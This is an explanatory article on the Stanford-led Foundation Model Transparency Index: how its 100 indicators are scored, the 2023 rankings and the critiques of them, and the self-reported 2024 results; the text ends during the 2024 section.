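# The Foundation Model Transparency Index and how AI developers' scores changed from 2023 to 2025

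## What the index measures and how a score is made

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a group of researchers led from Stanford University, scores companies that build large AI models. In each edition, every developer gets a mark out of 100 for how much it tells the public about its main model, including what data and computing power went into it, how the developer tested it, and how people use it. Across the three editions so far, the average mark was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

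The average score rose 21 points between the first and second editions of the index, in about half a year, then fell 17 points by the third. The averages alone can't show whether ranking developers made them disclose more, partly because the researchers scored ten developers the first time, fourteen the second and thirteen the third, and rewrote most of their questions before the third. Getting further requires looking closely at what earns a point, who awards it, and why anyone expected a ranking to change what companies publish.

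### The terms

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 are examples. Making one takes enormous amounts of data and computation, while adapting one takes far less. As a result, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues pointed out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a few companies build the models, and thousands of other companies and millions of consumers rely on them. The index scores the developers who build the models. Most are single companies, though a few are collaborations.

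Developers usually have several models and disclose more about some than others. OpenAI published plenty of detail about its speech model Whisper but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. The researchers therefore judge each developer on one flagship model, roughly its most prominent or most capable. The researchers chose the models themselves in 2023. Since then, developers that take part have chosen their own, with guidance to consider the resources spent, the model's capabilities and its effect on society. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) concede in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that a developer could choose whichever model it is most transparent about.

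In the index, transparency means that a developer has made information about its models and practices public. Some AI researchers use the word differently, for attempts to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Information that a company gives only to regulators, or to customers under contract, doesn't count toward its score. In 2024, some developers told the researchers that they share much more with customers than with the public.

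Openness is different from transparency, though people often use the words interchangeably. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses "openness" for public access to the model and "transparency" for public access to information. A developer can offer either one without the other. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen 3, run it and modify it, but they can't learn from the file what text Alibaba trained it on. Alibaba scored 26 in 2025, while Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses and doesn't release its weights, scored 72. Releasing the weights directly satisfies one indicator, which is worth one point. Open-weight developers have also tended to score higher in every edition, mostly because they disclose more about data and computing,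 but there are many exceptions.

### Who runs it, and what they declare

The project began with researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and Institute for Human-Centered AI, the MIT Media Lab, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. A board of five advises the team on how to measure transparency, compute scores and present findings. Its members are the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the legal scholar Daniel E. Ho, the political philosopher Danielle Allen, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Rumman Chowdhury, who heads a nonprofit that develops public evaluations of AI models. Two of them hold posts at the institutions where the project began, Narayanan as director of the Princeton center and Ho as a senior fellow at the Stanford institute.

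People with the expertise to grade AI companies have often worked for one, and the index's researchers have disclosed their ties. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Shayne Longpre was a student researcher at Google in 2022 and, when the first edition came out in 2023, was contributing to the nonprofit research arm of Cohere, another of the ten developers scored. Percy Liang had spent a year at Google a decade earlier and had consulted for Microsoft until May 2023. He is also a co-founder of Together AI, which the index has never scored. Longpre and the project's leader, Rishi Bommasani, had both contributed to BigScience, the collaboration behind one of the ten flagship models. Longpre later worked on projects affiliated with BigCode, whose model scored highest in 2024.

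The most recent tie between the index's team and a company it scores is Kevin Klyman's job at Google, which he started in October 2025. Klyman was a leading author of all three editions. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finalized every score before he started the job, that he did no further work on the project, and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Google scored 41 that year, right at the average. Bommasani declares that he helped write the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which seven of the thirteen developers had signed in full.

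None of this shows that anyone manipulated a score. The team publishes its decision on every indicator for every developer, so a suspicious reader can redo the scoring. That is probably the best protection against manipulation.

### From a hundred questions to a score

An indicator is a yes-or-no question about whether the public can find specific information. Every edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point, so a developer's score is the number of yes answers. The indicators fall into three groups, ranging from the resources used to build a model to the people who use it.

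| Group | Indicators in 2023 and 2024 | Indicators in 2025 | Examples of what a developer must make public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | 34 | Size of the training data, pay of data workers, computing power, energy use |
| Model | 33 | 30 | Model architecture, tests of capabilities and risks, safeguards |
| Downstream | 35 | 36 | Usage policy and how the developer enforces it, number and location of users |

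Every indicator counts equally, so a topic's weight in the score depends on how many indicators cover it. In 2023, ten indicators covered training data and two covered the user interface, so training data counted five times as much. A different but equally reasonable list of indicators would have produced different scores.

In every edition, the team first gathers what each developer has disclosed. In 2023 the researchers searched for this information themselves. Since then they have asked developers to report it, though in 2025 they had to write the reports for six developers that didn't. Two team members then independently score each indicator 0 or 1 and discuss any disagreements until they settle on a score.

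In 2023 the two scorers gave the same mark on 85.2% of the 1,000 combinations of developer and indicator. They matched on 85.3% of 1,400 combinations in 2024 and 89.4% of 1,300 in 2025. Chance would produce some of this agreement, because two people marking at random would agree about half the time. For 2023, Bommasani and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, which by convention counts as substantial agreement. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete.

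The two scorers initially disagreed on about 15 indicators per developer in 2023 and about 11 in 2025. Sometimes one of them had overlooked a document, and sometimes they read the indicator differently. A gap of a point or two between developers, such as the one-point gap between OpenAI and Stability AI in 2023, is too small to mean much. Both scorers belong to the research team, which in 2024 raised the possibility of using independent scorers in future.

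Each developer then sees its initial scores and may contest them in the response phase. In 2023, a developer could point only to material that was already public by September 15. Eight of the ten developers contested scores, nearly nine each on average, and gained an average of only 1.25 points. In later editions, developers could also publish new information during this phase. By 2025 the average gain had grown to 9.71 points, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs gained 19. Scores from the later editions therefore partly reflect how much effort a developer put into dealing with the graders, which matters when interpreting the rise and fall in scores.

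### One indicator, start to finish

One indicator, for example, is training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into building a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. To earn the point under the 2023 wording, a developer had to give the total in a suitable unit, to at least one significant figure (such as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). It also had to make clear whether the number covered only one training run or also the trial runs and auxiliary models. It didn't have to break the total down by stage.

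No developer earned the point in 2023. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 technical report that it would give no details of training compute. Several others had published facts from which an outsider could calculate an estimate or an upper limit, but they didn't get the point either, because a developer has to state the figure itself. The scorers apply this rule even when the answer seems obvious. For example, a company has to name the owner of the hardware it trained on to get the point for that indicator. The rule is meant to let anyone repeat the scoring without guessing.

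In 2024 Writer published a figure of the required kind. It reported 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, from 1,024 NVIDIA A100 chips running for 74 days, and put the total at 910,000 GPU hours. But that many chips running for that long comes to about 1.8 million hours, twice what Writer reported. This may not be an error, since the reported hours might cover only part of the 74 days. The standard for the point considers whether a developer states a figure, how precisely, and for what, but doesn't include checking that the figure is right.

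For 2025, the researchers split the indicator in two, with one point for disclosing the computing used in the final training run and another for disclosing all the computing used, including experiments. Only two of the thirteen developers, IBM and Writer, disclosed either figure. AI21 Labs had reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for the newer model the researchers scored in 2025.

A developer can also earn points for disclosing facts that reflect badly on it. The index's creators give the example of wages for data workers, the people who label or write training material. A developer that discloses paying them one cent an hour gets the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it does not. Similarly, a developer could earn the 2023 point for labor protections by reporting that it offered none. The rationale is that outsiders need to know how a company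 treats its workers before they can judge it.

A high score does not prove good conduct. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues worried that companies might present it as proof to ward off public scrutiny or stricter regulation. They also expected some gaming of the index, such as developers adding minor details on the easiest indicators without disclosing much of interest. They acknowledged scoring generously, usually rounding up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point. But because each indicator is scored 0 or 1, a developer that discloses most of what an indicator requires can get the same score on it as one that discloses nothing.

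### Why a ranking might change anything

The researchers wanted the index to change what companies publish as well as measure it, and they think outside pressure could help. A low score next to a rival's higher one is easy to report, and it gives journalists, policymakers, investors and customers a specific issue to raise with a company. Customers may have the most leverage, because they can ask for information before they sign a contract. Some developers told the team in 2024 that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Policymakers could also use the indicators when they draft disclosure rules.

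The index could also help employees push for disclosure from inside their companies. A hundred specific items are easier to act on than a general call for more transparency, and often a competitor has already shown that disclosure is possible. In 2023 the best developer scored only 54 out of 100, but at least one developer satisfied each of 82 indicators. "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" also suggests that companies sometimes withheld information simply because nobody there had considered publishing it. An employee who favors disclosure could show a manager the index and name the rivals that already publish the same information.

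This is plausible when a company has overlooked a disclosure, but less so when it has a reason to withhold one. If publishing the sources of its training data might expose a developer to copyright claims, an extra point or two on an index run by university researchers is unlikely to outweigh the legal risk.

All of this is hard to test because companies rarely explain why they change their practices, and several pressures tend to act on them at once. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 but cited two earlier cases as support.

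Lauren Kogen (2022) studied the Ranking Digital Rights index, which in 2018 ranked 26 of the world's largest information and communications companies on their policies on free expression and privacy. Kogen reviewed the ranking organization's internal documents and interviewed people who had dealt with it, including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen concluded that the index had clear influence and that such rankings can be useful to social movements. Interviews are a good way to learn how a ranking reaches decision-makers, but they can't show what the companies would have done without one. People who have spent time on a ranking may also tend to think it mattered.

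Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini's study of face recognition audits (2019) had a comparison group. In 2017, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse on some demographic groups than on others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini audited those three companies' systems again, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier work had not covered. The original three companies had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the gaps at Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those of the original three had been in 2017. If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too, so the pattern suggests that the public audit made the difference. However, five systems is a very small sample, and the companies audited first were not chosen at random.

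The index also differs from an audit of a face recognition system, which an auditor can run on test photographs to count the errors without the company's help. The index's researchers can give credit only for what a developer has chosen to publish, so a developer that loses interest in the index can score lower without changing how it builds or sells its models.

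## October 2023: the first ranking of ten developers

### Why the researchers built it

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that left out much of what such reports usually cover, including the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, and how the company assembled the training data and trained the model. OpenAI said it withheld these details mainly because of competition and safety.

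Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the AI industry was growing more secretive as its products spread, with GPT-4 as their leading example. They feared a repeat of what had happened with social media, where in their view companies' secrecy about moderation and data sharing had contributed to the massacres of Rohingya in Myanmar and to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Governments were also starting to write rules for AI, and Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that without transparency, regulators "can't even pose the right questions."

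The claim that transparency was declining rested on examples, because the first edition had no earlier scores for comparison. There were also counterexamples, such as Anthropic publishing much more about Claude 2 than it had about the original Claude.

### Choosing developers and searching for evidence

In September 2023, the UK's competition regulator counted 160 foundation models from more than 50 organizations. The researchers picked ten developers, looking for influential models, variety in how developers released them and what the models did, and established companies that they could score again later.

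Three of the ten flagship models were open-weight: Meta's Llama 2, Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion 2, and BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ came from BigScience, a year-long research collaboration started and led by Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting other people's AI models. The researchers scored it under Hugging Face's name because they wanted to track a company over time.

Seven of the ten developers were based in the United States. The team thought some East Asian developers were important enough to score, but these had often published too little to be scored. The average score of 37 therefore probably overstates how transparent the industry was in 2023.

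To find out what a developer had disclosed, the researchers gave each indicator a set of keywords. They used Google to search the developer's website for the model's name plus each keyword, and read the first ten results. For GPT-4's energy use, for example, they searched openai.com for "gpt-4 energy". They used private browser windows so that Google wouldn't personalize the results, and they kept archived copies of the pages they relied on. They also had a list of core documents for each model, such as technical reports, terms of service and model cards (short standard descriptions of a model). If they found nothing about how a developer distributed its model, they sometimes tried the product itself.

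Kevin Klyman argued at the launch that if researchers search this rigorously and find nothing, the company hasn't been transparent. That seems a fair standard for public information, since most people would give up much sooner. But researchers can overlook information, and the developer then misses a point it deserves.

The rebuttal was the main protection against this. The team sent every company its 100 scores, with a source and a written justification for each, and allowed two business weeks for objections. All ten companies replied, and all but Google and AI21 Labs contested at least one score. Few scores changed, but the team clarified some definitions that the objections had shown to be unclear. The team had promised to keep the correspondence private, so outsiders can't check how well it handled the objections.

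### The scores

| Developer | Flagship model | Open weights | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | Yes | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | Yes | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | No | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | No | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
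| Anthropic | Claude 2 | No | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Cohere | Command | No | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | No | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | No | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | No | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Average | | | 7.2 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 37 |

Developers with similar totals could disclose very different things. OpenAI scored one point higher than Stability AI overall. Stability AI earned more than twice as many upstream points, but OpenAI made up the difference mainly by publishing more about its model's abilities and risks.

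Developers disclosed least about what went into their models. They earned 17% of the available points on data labor, meaning the work of the people who write, label and check training data. Half of those points went to BLOOMZ, for which volunteers supplied data. Developers also earned 17% of the points on computing, and two-thirds of those went to Meta and Stability AI. Three developers scored zero on all 32 upstream indicators, which cover these inputs.

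Developers scored lowest on impact, earning 11% of the available points. Eight developers earned one of the seven points and the other two earned none. No developer said how many people its model affected, which countries they lived in or which industries used the model. None described a way for people harmed by its model to seek redress.

Developers were also more willing to publish their models' strengths than their weaknesses. They earned 62% of the points on capabilities but only 24% on risks and 26% on steps to reduce those risks. Eight gave examples of what their model could do, but only Cohere gave examples of what its model did badly. A customer who relied on these disclosures could easily trust the product too much.

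The three open-weight developers averaged 51 points and the seven closed ones averaged 31. Most of the gap came from upstream indicators, where open-weight developers earned 53% of the points and closed developers 9%. Downstream the two groups were closer, at 49% and 43%. The open-weight lead there was surprising because a company that runs its model on its own servers can see how people use it, while a company that lets anyone download the model mostly can't. The closed developers had better access to this information but didn't publish it. The researchers warned against assuming that every open developer is more transparent, because the sample included only three, all of them well funded.

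### What the figure of 82 shows

Of the 82 indicators that at least one developer satisfied, 71 were satisfied by two or more. The researchers took this as evidence that developers could disclose far more than they did. Even Meta could have gained 28 points by disclosing what other developers already did. Companies have a harder time arguing that a disclosure would ruin their business when a competitor has already made it and is still operating.

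For each of 82 indicators, at least one developer earned the point. This is a good argument that any one of those disclosures is feasible, but a weaker argument that one company could make them all. No company had done so, and the developer that published a given fact may have been the one for which publishing it was easiest. Hugging Face was the only developer to earn the points for naming its data sources, explaining how it selected them, and saying who employed its data workers and where they lived. Its model, BLOOMZ, came from a research project whose purpose included openness, so it is weak evidence of how hard the same disclosures would be for Google.

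The researchers' score sheets show that 62 indicators were satisfied by at least one of the seven closed developers. Only open-weight developers satisfied another 20, including model size, energy use, carbon emissions and access to the training data. The closed developers' combined 62 is 14 points above the best score among them and double their average, so the case that developers can feasibly improve holds up even without the open-weight examples.

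No developer satisfied the remaining 18 indicators, so they don't have this kind of support. Some would have taken real work to satisfy, such as describing the people who created text scraped from the web, but others would have taken only a sentence. For example, a developer could have earned the point on redress by stating that it offered none.

### Press coverage and Amazon's objection

The index got a lot of attention for an academic project. Stanford CRFM lists coverage in The New York Times, Reuters, Wired, The Atlantic and Politico, among other outlets. Axios and Fortune treated the scores as exam results in their headlines, *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023) and Lazzaro's *AI’s big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs* (2023). Fortune called the index perhaps the most comprehensive attempt of its kind up to then.

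"Flunked" was the journalists' interpretation, since the index has no pass mark, but the researchers encouraged it. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that Meta's score wasn't the goal and that he wanted "everyone trying to get to 80, 90, or possibly 100." Some reports also got the scores wrong. ThePrint, an Indian news site, gave Meta 53, OpenAI 47 and Amazon 11, each one point lower than in the paper.

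Amazon spokesman Nathan Strauss told Axios that Titan Text was still in private preview and that it was too early to judge the model's transparency before its general release. His objection was fair for some indicators. For instance, Amazon had no public interface for the model by the September cutoff, so it couldn't earn the two points for what users see on screen.

But the early stage of Amazon's product explains only a small part of its score. If Amazon had earned every point for its user interface, records of model updates, a feedback channel and guidance to customers, it would have gained eight points and reached 20, still one behind Inflection, whose model also wasn't generally available to outside developers. Amazon also scored zero on its training data, workers and computing, all of which it could have described before release.

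### The critique from open-model researchers

The most detailed criticism came from people who work on open models. On October 26, eight days after the launch announcement, Nathan Lambert posted *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), written with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. It also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases its models openly. The four disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. The index paper's acknowledgments list Biderman among the people whose discussions informed the project.

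The critics mainly objected that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They argued that machine learning researchers call a project transparent when it releases its data, model and evaluation procedures so that others can check and reproduce the work. By that standard, they said, GPT-4 deserved a score of zero, but the index gave it 48.

None of OpenAI's 48 points came from disclosing its model's size, architecture, training computation or data sources, so it did lose points for withholding those facts. It got half the points on "model basics" for saying that GPT-4 accepts text and images, saying that it produces text, and putting the key facts in one document. Another 21 points, the highest downstream score of any developer, were for things such as usage rules and update logs. Those help a business decide whether to build on GPT-4, but they're almost useless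 to a scientist who wants to reproduce it. The two sides disagree mainly about who transparency is for, since they mostly agree on what OpenAI disclosed.

The critics had a stronger case when they said that the index mixes disclosure with product policy. A developer can in principle earn most of the points by admitting that it doesn't do something, but some indicators require it to act. For example, it earns the point for disclaimers only if it shows them to users, and the point for outside testing of capabilities only if an outsider has tested them. The critics also complained that writing about hypothetical harms counts as transparency. This is true of one or two of the seven risk indicators, but five require actual evaluations or enough detail to repeat them.

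The critics' own definition has a similar problem, however, since releasing a model's weights is something a developer does with its product.

### Does the index favor commercial services?

Critics from EleutherAI said more than ten of the index's indicators make no sense for a model that researchers release for anyone to download. Hugging Face doesn't run BLOOMZ as a service with customer accounts, so it has no user bans to explain. It also can't know what share of BLOOMZ's applications belong to each industry without spying on people who downloaded the model, which would violate their trust.

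The results partly support this. Closed developers had higher average scores for usage policy, rules for model behavior, and risks and safeguards. OpenAI earned four of the five points for usage policy, and BLOOMZ earned one.

Scoring the developers without the ten indicators on usage policy, model behavior and user interface gives one measure of the effect. On the other 90, Meta and BLOOMZ tie at 56%, Stability AI gets 47% and OpenAI 44%. The ten indicators therefore helped OpenAI, which would otherwise have finished behind all three open-weight developers, but removing them raises BLOOMZ's score by only three percentage points.

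The seven indicators on impact had even less effect on the ranking. They lowered every developer's score, because none disclosed the industries, countries or number of people its model affected. Five closed developers earned a point for describing how they monitor use, and the three open-weight developers earned one for counting applications that used their models. The researchers acknowledged that they had scored these counts generously, accepting a count of the demonstration apps on Hugging Face's own platform.

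The index's creators told the critics that a developer could earn the relevant points by stating that it doesn't store or sell user data. The critics replied that it was unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might ask about. That reply is strong for BLOOMZ, which was released well before the list of indicators existed, but weaker for later models, whose developers can read the list first.

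### How much are open weights worth?

The critics also thought the index gave too little credit for releasing the model and its data. They counted three points out of 100 for what they considered the most fundamental questions, one for the weights and two for the data. An earlier version of their post had overlooked the point for weights, and they corrected it with an apology.

The index's team replied that releasing weights helps a developer earn six points, including those for outside access, version tracking and a policy on retiring old models. The critics found that OpenAI had earned five of the six for GPT-4 without releasing the model's weights. They were right, but OpenAI was unusual among closed developers. The other six earned between zero and four of these points, while all three open-weight developers earned all six. Openness was therefore worth more in practice than the critics'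 count suggests, though a closed company with good documentation could get most of the same credit.

A related complaint was that some pairs of indicators measure the same thing, which doubles its weight. The scores support this for at least two pairs. One pair covers access to training data, and the other covers testing for unintended harms and making those tests repeatable. Within each pair, the same two developers earned both points. Bommasani and colleagues had deliberately split complicated questions to make each part simpler to score.

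### Would companies chase points?

Both sides cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The critics predicted a "pay-to-win game" in which big companies would hire staff to write a document for every indicator, whether or not anyone learned anything from it, and small teams would be unable to keep up. They thought the researchers' remark that 82 points were already achievable read like instructions for companies that wanted to appear transparent.

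This worry is realistic because the rules are generous, and the researchers had listed it among their own limitations. Still, a disclosure that takes little effort can be informative. For example, the critics feared that the indicator on detecting machine-generated content would push companies to promote detectors that don't work. Only Stability AI earned that point, though a developer could also have earned it by honestly saying that it had no detector.

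The 2023 scores show no sign that wealth helped developers score higher. The three technology giants, Meta, Google and Amazon, averaged 35, and the seven smaller developers averaged 38. This doesn't refute the prediction, because companies couldn't try to improve their rank until the first ranking came out.

### Did the researchers score BLOOMZ wrongly?

The critics rescored BLOOMZ and gave it 85%, compared with the index's 53%. If they were right, the most transparent model in the ranking had lost about a third of the available points to mistakes and unsuitable questions. But they published a corrected score only for BLOOMZ, a model they had ties to. A more lenient reading of the indicators might also have raised the other nine models' scores.

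Some of the critics' examples look like clear scoring errors. The index gave BLOOMZ no point for naming the owner of the hardware used to train it, although the critics say that the BLOOMZ paper names the owner and that the model's documentation links to the paper. The critics wrongly concluded that the researchers must have excluded academic papers. The search protocol lists the BLOOMZ paper among the documents to check, so if the paper does name the owner, someone overlooked it.

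The dispute over data is harder to settle. The critics wrote that the index marked BLOOMZ as not sharing details of its data, but BLOOMZ earned six of the ten points for data, more than any other model, and both points for data access. It missed the four points for describing the data's creators, copyright status, licenses and personal information. The researchers acknowledged that BigScience had taken important steps to document these for BLOOM, the model BLOOMZ is based on, but said it hadn't done so for the data it added afterward.

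The critics answered that BLOOMZ's model card links directly to those details. The search protocol gives some reason to believe them, since its list of core documents includes BLOOM's web page but not BLOOMZ's. Hugging Face contested some of its scores, though, so the researchers may have seen BLOOMZ's page anyway.

The critics also asked why the researchers had chosen BLOOMZ, since BigScience had built BLOOM specifically to show how to develop a model transparently. They objected to labeling BLOOMZ as Hugging Face's model because only four of the BLOOMZ paper's 19 authors worked there. The researchers had explained the label in their paper, but a research collaboration still fits awkwardly into a ranking of companies.

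A few of the critics' complaints were inaccurate. They said the index requires people to disclose where they live and how much they earn, but it asks developers how much data workers are paid as a group and which countries those workers are in. They also said the paper didn't report how much scores changed during the rebuttal, but it gives the average change. The paper does contain mistakes. For example, its text says that no company earned the point for reducing copyrighted material in training data, but its table gives that point to BLOOMZ.

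Errors like the one about hardware are hard to avoid when outsiders search for a thousand answers. The researchers had said at the launch that they would rather verify information than search for it.

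## May 2024: developers report on themselves and scores rise

### Asking instead of searching

For the second edition, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each point, but asked every developer for a transparency report instead of searching the web. The report set out, indicator by indicator, what the developer disclosed about its flagship model. Developers could include unpublished information if they agreed to make it public.

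Bommasani and colleagues expected self-reporting to fix several problems with the 2023 search. Companies know their own documents, so they should overlook less than outsiders do. A direct answer is also easier to score than a remark in a technical paper that may not bear on the question. Having companies collect the information also saved the team a lot of work.

The new rules were stricter in one respect. In 2023, the researchers sometimes found that a disclosure met an indicator even though the company didn't think so. In 2024, they accepted the company's judgment in such cases and gave developers no points they hadn't claimed.

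The change also altered what the scores measure. The 2023 scores cover only what companies had published by their own choice, while the 2024 scores also cover what companies agreed to publish when the graders asked them before scoring. Because the questions were identical, the two averages look more comparable than they are.

### Who took part

In December 2023 and January 2024, the team wrote to the leaders of 19 companies, and 14 agreed to prepare reports. Eight of the 14 had been in the first edition. The six newcomers were Microsoft, IBM, Writer, the American startup Adept, the French startup Mistral, and Aleph Alpha, a German company that builds models mainly for businesses.

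Five companies sent no report: Cohere, Inflection, xAI, Databricks and the Chinese startup 01.AI. Cohere and Inflection, which had scored 34 and 21 in 2023, declined, and the researchers didn't say why. None of the five received a score, so a company could avoid a low score by not reporting.

The team invited only companies, which ruled out the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, two nonprofits that publish their data and methods in unusual detail. It also invited only developers whose leaders it had some connection to, which left out several important developers in Asia, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

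Hugging Face returned in 2024 with different partners and a different model, StarCoder, which writes computer code. StarCoder came from BigCode, an open research collaboration that Hugging Face supports with the software company ServiceNow.

Microsoft chose Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters (weights), as its flagship. AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 has 60 billion. Microsoft's choice seems to conflict with the researchers' guidance to consider the resources spent, but they had no way to check a company's choice.

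### From first draft to published report

The developers sent their reports in February 2024, and the researchers scored them in March. During the response phase in April, the researchers and companies exchanged emails and held video calls, in which the companies explained their answers and often added new ones. Each company then checked its final report and approved its release. The index was published on May 21, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stanford HAI says generative AI model transparency is improving* (2024). All 14 reports are available through Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024).

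The researchers hoped that developers would keep publishing such reports. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a February 2024 paper by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, had proposed a standard format based on the reports that social media companies publish on matters such as government requests for user data. The White House and the G7 had also asked AI developers for transparency reports in their voluntary codes of conduct. The researchers described the 14 reports they had collected as rudimentary transparency reports.

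### Inside AI21 Labs' report

The published report on Jurassic-2, Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), shows how this worked in practice. Each entry gives the question, the scoring rule, the company's answer, the score, and sometimes the scorers' reason. It also has a label for new disclosure, meaning information that a developer made public for the first time through the index's own process. A few entries, shortened:

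| Indicator | What AI21 Labs disclosed | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Data size | 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | Yes |
| Model size | 60 billion parameters | Yes |
| Hardware | 768 NVIDIA A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips | Yes |
| Energy | 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours | Yes |
| Filtering of harmful data | None | Yes |
| People who created the data | Internet users in general are mostly wealthy, younger and male | No, because this describes the internet and not the dataset |
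| Labor protections for data workers | Contracts forbid publishing them, but customers can see them under a confidentiality agreement | No, because the information isn't public |
| Copyright status of the data | Nothing | No |

Some of these entries are useful to outsiders. For example, anyone can now check AI21 Labs' reported training compute, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, against the size of the model and its training data. A common rule of thumb, about six operations per parameter per token, gives 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close enough to make the reported figure believable.

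Other entries took little effort. AI21 Labs earned six points by reporting that it had no data augmentation, harmful-content filtering, outside partners, extra software dependencies, government inquiries, or procedure for giving outsiders usage data. These answers have some value, since a customer might well want to know that nobody filtered the training data for harmful content. The company also used almost the same paragraph about how it monitors accounts to answer five indicators, and earned all five points.

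The scorers didn't accept everything developers submitted. AI21 Labs used the same set of examples in six entries, including a list of great historical leaders that became less Western after the model was trained further. The scorers gave it the three points for demonstrating limitations, risks and safeguards, but not the three that required evaluations.

The scorers were less strict about contradictions. AI21 Labs wrote that no third parties were involved in developing Jurassic-2, but also that outside organizations helped filter and augment its data. Elsewhere it wrote that it did no data augmentation. It got the points for all three answers. The company may have understood the terms differently from one question to the next, but a reader can't tell which answers are accurate.

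AI21 Labs earned five more points by citing results from HELM, a set of tests that Stanford CRFM created and runs, as independent evaluations of its model's abilities, risks and reliability. The tests were independent of AI21 Labs, but CRFM also runs the index, so it had in effect done some of the company's disclosure for it.

### The scores

The table shows the scores that Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues published in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), alongside the 2023 scores of the eight returning developers.

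| Developer | Flagship model in 2024 | Open weights | Upstream (of 32) | 2024 total | 2023 total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow | StarCoder | Yes | 32 | 85 | 53 (BLOOMZ) | +32 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | No | 21 | 75 | 25 (same model) | +50 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous Supreme | No | 21 | 75 | – | – |
| IBM | Granite | No | 22 | 64 | – | – |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 | Yes | 20 | 62 | – | – |
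| Meta | Llama 2 | Yes | 15 | 60 | 54 (same model) | +6 |
| Stability AI | Stable Video Diffusion | Yes | 17 | 58 | 47 (Stable Diffusion 2) | +11 |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | No | 20 | 56 | – | – |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Yes | 15 | 55 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | No | 7 | 51 | 36 (Claude 2) | +15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | No | 7 | 49 | 48 (same model) | +1 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | No | 6 | 47 | 40 (PaLM 2) | +7 |
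| Amazon | Titan Text Express | No | 3 | 41 | 12 (Titan Text) | +29 |
| Adept | Fuyu-8B | Yes | 1 | 33 | – | – |
| Average | | | 14.8 | 58 | 37 (ten developers) | |

Developers' scores differed most on the upstream indicators, which cover what goes into a model. StarCoder earned every upstream point and Adept's Fuyu-8B earned one. Scores were much closer on the other two groups of indicators. Every developer earned between 14 and 25 of the 33 model points and between 18 and 29 of the 35 downstream points.

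The gap between open-weight and closed developers almost disappeared. Open-weight developers had averaged 20 points more in 2023, but in 2024 they averaged 59 and closed developers averaged 57. The gap between the medians was a little wider, at 5.5 points. Adept's low score pulled the open-weight average down, but closed developers had also disclosed much more about how they built their models, while still keeping the weights private. They earned 42% of the upstream points, up from 9%.

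Amazon's gain of 29 points partly supports its complaint in 2023 that the researchers had scored Titan Text too early. By the second edition, Amazon was selling the model through its cloud service. It earned 26 of the 29 points on the model and downstream indicators, many of which are easier to satisfy once a product has customers. It still disclosed little about its training data or computing, and its upstream score rose only from 0 to 3.

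All eight returning developers raised their total scores, but some lost points on particular topics. Google earned two fewer points on training data for Gemini than it had for PaLM 2. Anthropic lost a point on basic facts about its model and another on data labor, and Stability AI lost one on computing.

### What developers disclosed for the first time

Every developer disclosed something new. Together they made 233 new disclosures, an average of 16.6 indicators per developer. These raised the average score by only 14.2 points because some were too vague or incomplete to earn a point. Developers made more new disclosures about data labor than about any other topic, and computing and usage policy each accounted for more than a tenth of the total.

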